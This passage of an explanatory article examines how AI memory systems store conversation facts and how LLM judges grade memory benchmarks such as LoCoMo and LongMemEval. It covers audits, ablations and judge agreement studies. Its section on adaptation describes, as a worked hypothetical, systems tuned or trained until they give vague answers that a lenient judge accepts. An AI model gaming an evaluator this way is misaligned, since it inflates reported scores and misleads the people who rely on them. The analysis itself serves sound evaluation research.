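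This check stops the LLM from storing a value that nobody mentioned. It wouldn't stop Dana's entry, because "move to Lyon in May" is an exact quote from her message. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that matching words can't guarantee the same meaning and that the code may reject valid paraphrases. The system keeps the original message, but its searches return the rewritten version, so the model that answers Dana's questions may never see the word "might".

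A third approach leaves the entry as it is and links it to the original conversation. In *From Lossy to Verified* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a small model checks whether the stored summaries are enough to answer a question. If they aren't, the system follows the links and reads the original text. This can recover a detail that the summary dropped, but only if the model detects that something is missing. It may not do so for an entry like "Dana is moving to Lyon in May", which looks complete.

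### What the checks gained

All three papers include an ablation, a test in which the researchers remove one part of a system and measure the difference.

| System | Part removed | Measure | With it | Without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues | Cascade | Accuracy of stored entries, HaluMem | 94.7% | 93.4% |
| Yang and colleagues | Cascade | Correct answers, HaluMem | 63.4% | 60.4% |
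| Yang and colleagues | Cascade | Hallucinated answers, HaluMem | 17.4% | 21.4% |
| Lu and colleagues | Code check | Correct answers, GroupMemBench | 68.2% | 65.9% |
| Zhu and colleagues | Links to the original text | Correct answers, LoCoMo | 85.1% | 83.6% |

The gains are modest, though the first row probably understates the cascade's effect. The "accuracy" figures that Yang and colleagues list for Mem0 and Memobase match HaluMem's target precision, which leaves out many invented entries. The drop in hallucinated answers is better evidence that the cascade works. Omitted answers rose slightly, from 18.3% to 19.1%, so the cascade may also have removed some valid facts.

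The code check's 2.3 points equal about 17 of GroupMemBench's 745 questions. The full system's 95% confidence interval runs from 64.8% to 71.4%, which includes the score without the check. For the last row, Zhu and colleagues measured how well links help a system find evidence, not whether the entries were right.

None of these ablations reports how many unsupported entries the check stopped or how many valid ones it rejected. Answer accuracy is a poor substitute for these counts because most questions don't involve an unsupported entry. A developer can get both numbers by labeling a few hundred proposed entries before turning on the check, as Liu and Zhao did.

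A single check before storage also doesn't catch errors introduced later, and many systems keep merging and rewriting their notes. Liu and Zhao tracked entries through repeated rewriting and counted how many changed whether an event was planned, uncertain or real. For Gemma, the share rose from 15.8% at first extraction to 78.1% by the fourth round, and for Qwen from 12.0% to 92.6%. The mix of entries and settings also changed between rounds, so rewriting may not account for all of the increase. But a system that stored "Dana may move to Lyon in May if she gets a job" should check every new version against Dana's message. If it compares each version only with the previous one, it could accept the small changes from "may move" to "plans to move" and then to "is moving".

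## Grading answers in the LoCoMo and LongMemEval memory tests

Most published comparisons of memory systems grade answers instead of stored entries. The system reads some conversations, saves entries to its store and answers questions about the conversations. An LLM judge then compares each answer with the test's *reference answer*, and the score is the share of answers the judge accepts.

LoCoMo and LongMemEval are two especially common memory tests. LoCoMo has ten long conversations and, in its usual form, 1,540 questions. LongMemEval has 500 questions, each with its own history of chats between a user and an assistant. In the version that *EverMemOS* (Hu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) used, each history has about 115,000 tokens. Many current models can read that much at once, so they could answer without a memory store.

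### Why a right answer doesn't verify the store

In LoCoMo and LongMemEval, the judge checks the system's answer against a reference answer, without seeing the memory store or the conversation. Suppose the test asks which city Dana has talked about moving to, and the reference answer is "Lyon". A system that stored "Dana is moving to Lyon in May" will answer "Lyon" and get full marks, although the conversation doesn't support that entry.

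A system can also answer correctly without finding the expected evidence. When Hu and colleagues let their system retrieve only one stored episode per question, it missed every session marked as evidence for 429 LoCoMo questions but still answered 52 of them (12%) correctly. With three episodes, it answered 25 of 125 such questions (20%) correctly. Hu and colleagues explain this mainly by people mentioning important facts in several sessions, but the model sometimes inferred the answer from related text.

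A system can also answer wrongly when it has the evidence. *LAZYMEM* (Yu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) gave a model the exact messages that contain the evidence for each LoCoMo question, and the judge accepted only 75% of its answers. In one of the paper's LongMemEval examples, the system's memory contained the ages of both people, 21 and 32, but the model replied that it couldn't determine the difference. *REMem* (Shu, Jonnalagedda and colleagues, 2026) examined 100 of its system's errors on LoCoMo. In 18 of them, the system had retrieved the evidence but claimed that there was no information.

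Zhu and colleagues give their judge a stricter prompt for checking whether stored summaries are enough to answer a question than for grading final answers. For the summaries, they tell the judge to look for explicit information and add, "Do NOT count vague/related information as sufficient". For final answers, they tell it to "be generous with your grading" and to accept an answer if it "touches on the same topic" as the reference answer. Shu and colleagues also grade with the prompts from Mem0's own tests, so this kind of instruction affects scores in several papers.

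### The audit of LoCoMo

A generous prompt helps when a correct answer is longer than the reference answer or is worded differently. It can also lead the judge to accept answers that contain no useful information. For example, if the question is when Dana plans to move and the reference answer is "May", the judge could accept "Dana has been thinking about a move for work" because it touches on the same topic, even though it gives no date.

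Penfield Labs' *We audited LoCoMo* (2026) tested whether a language-model judge would accept wrong answers. For each of the 1,540 questions, the auditors generated a wrong answer that stayed on topic but missed every specific detail. GPT-4o mini, using the prompts from published evaluations, accepted 62.8% of them. It rejected about 89% of answers with specific mistakes, such as a wrong name or date. Penfield Labs doesn't say in the post what it sells, so readers can't tell from the post whether the company competes with the systems whose scores it questions.

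The auditors also found 99 errors in the reference answers, affecting 6.4% of the questions. One reference answer names a Ferrari 488 GTB, but the conversation mentions only "this beauty" and the photo's caption describes a red sports car. The model name appears only in a search term that annotators used to find the photo. Another answer gives a Sunday for "last Saturday", and 24 questions attribute a statement to the wrong speaker.

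Yu and colleagues found faulty answers for 19 of the 314 questions they used (6.1%), a similar share. Neither figure depends on trusting an LLM judge, and anyone can check the errors against the conversations.

If a judge always followed the faulty reference answers, a perfect system would score about 93.6%. Hu and colleagues report 93.05% for EverMemOS, or about 107 wrong answers. If 99 of those came from faulty reference answers, the system would have made only about eight mistakes on the other 1,441 questions. More likely, the judges accepted some answers that differed from a faulty reference answer, or the system sometimes made the same mistake as the reference answer. Either way, LoCoMo can no longer distinguish well between the top systems.

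### Studies that found close agreement

Several developers of memory systems have compared their judges with people and found few disagreements. Hu and colleagues, who work for EverMind and Shanda Group, took 25 questions from each test and had five people judge every answer. Their protocol uses GPT-4o mini, the same model as in the audit. Its verdicts matched 98.4% of the human judgments on LoCoMo (Cohen's kappa 0.89) and 99.2% on LongMemEval (kappa 0.98).

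These results say little about wrong answers, because the sample had very few. Rearranging the formula for kappa gives the disagreement expected by chance:

1 − p_e = (1 − p_o) / (1 − κ) = 0.016 / 0.109 = 0.147.

If the judge and the human raters rejected the same share q of the answers, this equals 2q(1 − q), so q is about 8%, or two of the 25 LoCoMo answers. The same calculation gives about six rejected answers for LongMemEval. We therefore can't tell from the study how the judge grades vague wrong answers, because the sample may not have included any. The raters also compared each answer with the reference answer, so they wouldn't have noticed when the reference was wrong.

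In a much larger check by Yu and colleagues, three experts reviewed all 5,068 verdicts on answers from 13 methods and could consult the conversations. They agreed with 93.5% of the verdicts overall, 97.4% on LongMemEval and 92.2% on LoCoMo. But they saw each verdict before giving their own, so they may have been swayed by it, like the assessors at TREC.

Tests on other memory benchmarks give similar figures. In *MemArena* (2026), GPT-4o mini matched the majority of three people on 96.7% of 300 answers, with a kappa of 0.93. These two figures imply that at least about a third of the answers were wrong, which makes this better evidence than the 50 questions above. The judge disagreed with the majority only ten times, so it accepted at most about a tenth of the wrong answers. The answer judge in *EvalMem* also agreed with people on 96.7% of answers.

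The judge and the annotator in *A-TMA* (2026) could also call an answer partially correct, and their agreement on 50 LoCoMo answers fell to 72%. Many of the disagreements came from relative dates and from answers that named the right thing but left out a required qualifier. The paper reports 93% agreement on its whole sample of 100 answers when partially correct answers count as acceptable. An answer that drops Dana's "might" could pass under that rule.

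### How both findings can be true

The audit and the agreement studies measure different things. The auditors asked how often the judge accepts a vague wrong answer, while the other studies asked how often it is right about the answers that systems normally give. If only 2% of those answers are vague and wrong, accepting 63% of them costs

0.02 × 0.63 = 0.0126,

or about 1.3 percentage points of agreement. A judge with this weakness could still agree with people on well over 95% of the answers.

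This explains how overall agreement can be high, but not the kinds of errors that Yu and colleagues found on LoCoMo. Two percent of their 3,768 LoCoMo answers is about 75, and a judge that accepted 63% of those would have wrongly accepted about 47, whereas the experts found one wrong acceptance.

This may be because Yu and colleagues used DeepSeek-V4-Pro as the judge, with the official prompts from the two benchmarks, while the auditors used GPT-4o mini. The experts may also have missed some vague answers after seeing that the judge had accepted them. Giving the audit's vague answers to DeepSeek-V4-Pro with the same official prompts would help distinguish between these explanations.

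### What happens when systems adapt to the judge

The 2% can change as developers tune their memory systems. They often try several prompts and settings and keep the version with the highest score. If the judge accepts vague answers, this process will favor versions that give them, even if nobody intends it.

Suppose a system answers 1,000 questions and gets 780 right. Before tuning, 200 of its 220 wrong answers contain a specific error and 20 are vague. After tuning, all 220 are vague. The judge accepts every right answer, 11% of the specific errors and 63% of the vague answers.

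| | Right | Specific errors | Vague and wrong | Accepted by the judge | Reported score | Agreement with people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before tuning | 780 | 200 | 20 | 815 | 81.5% | 96.5% |
| After tuning | 780 | 0 | 220 | 919 | 91.9% | 86.1% |

The reported score rises by more than ten points, although the system has no more information than before. A developer who validated the judge before tuning would still report 96.5% agreement, but that figure no longer applies.

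The usual form of LoCoMo makes this worse because it leaves out the 446 questions whose answers aren't in the conversations. Without them, "I don't know" is never correct, so a vague answer always scores at least as well. Shu and colleagues kept these questions in their tests and found that Mem0 declined to answer only 8.1% of them.

Training can have the same effect more directly. Zhu and colleagues use LLM verdicts to label training examples for the model that decides when to consult the original conversation. If the judge accepts vague answers during training, the model may learn that such answers are good enough. Yu and colleagues also trained their system with an LLM judge, but sensibly used a different model to grade the final answers.

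A developer can test for this problem by writing a vague wrong answer to each question and counting how many the judge accepts. After tuning, people should label a new sample of the system's answers that includes enough wrong ones to estimate the judge's true negative rate.

### Which way the errors go

Some judges are too lenient and others too strict. Shu and colleagues checked 100 LoCoMo answers by hand and disagreed with the judge on seven. The judge had accepted five answers with incomplete lists or errors about time, and rejected two valid paraphrases. Its average score was therefore 74%, compared with 71% for the human check. The judge's scores still correlated much more strongly with the human scores (0.83) than F1 based on shared words did (0.55).

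On the same test, Yu and colleagues' judge made almost only the opposite mistake:

| Study | Items checked | Wrongly credited | Wrongly rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yu and colleagues, LoCoMo | 3,768 | 0.03% | 7.8% |
| Yu and colleagues, LongMemEval | 1,300 | 1.2% | 1.4% |
| Shu and colleagues, LoCoMo | 100 | 5% | 2% |

The two LoCoMo rows show opposite biases, so the test alone doesn't determine the direction of the bias. The rows use different judges and prompts. Yu and colleagues' judge often rejected correct answers over small differences, such as "3" instead of "3 weddings". It also rejected correct answers followed by a caution such as "no exact date is given".

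*RUMBA* (2026), a Russian-language memory benchmark, shows that two judges can be biased in opposite directions on the same test. Of the errors that changed a verdict between right and wrong, 37 of the 58 by the judge POLLUX were too strict, while 36 of the 47 by DeepSeek-R1 were too lenient.

### Whether rankings change

If a judge underrates every system by the same amount, the ranking stays the same. On LoCoMo, Yu and colleagues found that the judge underrated all 12 methods it graded, but by anywhere from 4 to 11 percentage points. The table shows the five best methods that had to find the evidence themselves. The two called RAG simply retrieve the 20 or 50 most relevant messages and give them to the answering model.

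| Method | Judge's score | Score after human correction |
|---|---|---|
| LazyMem with a 32-billion-parameter model | 69% | 75% |
| LazyMem with a 4-billion-parameter model | 68% | 75% |
| NanoMemory | 68% | 72% |
| RAG, 20 messages | 67% | 74% |
| RAG, 50 messages | 66% | 74% |

NanoMemory drops from a tie for second place to fifth place, behind both versions of plain retrieval. The two LazyMem versions remain the top two, but they lead plain retrieval by only about one point, or three questions. On LongMemEval, the top two methods also stay the same, while some lower-ranked methods change places.

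Many papers don't test rankings this directly. *AMA-Bench* (2026), a memory test for agents, reports that its judge graded 92.7% of 300 answers correctly and that four other judges mostly agreed with it. The paper takes this as a sign that the choice of judge doesn't affect the ranking of methods. But all 300 answers came from tests of one model, GPT-5.2, so they can't show whether the judge favors some systems over others. Agreement between judges is also weak evidence, because different LLMs often make the same mistakes. *MEMLENS* (Ren, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which tests memory for conversations that include images, reports a kappa of 0.93 between its judge and a second model, but it also checks the judge against the consensus of three people.

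Differences between papers are larger still. Four of them report LoCoMo scores for Mem0:

| Tested by | Questions | Model that answered | Mem0's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu and colleagues | 1,540 | GPT-4.1 mini | 68.4% |
| Hu and colleagues | 1,540 | GPT-4.1 mini | 64.2% |
| Shu and colleagues | 1,986 | GPT-4.1 mini | 49.7% |
| Yu and colleagues | 314 | Qwen 3 32B | 45% |

Correcting the judge's errors raises the last score to 56%, so those errors explain only part of the gap. Shu and colleagues also included the unanswerable questions, which Mem0 rarely declined to answer. They ran Mem0's open-source version, while Hu and colleagues used the official service. A developer who compares a new system's score with a Mem0 score from another paper could see a 20-point lead that comes entirely from such choices.
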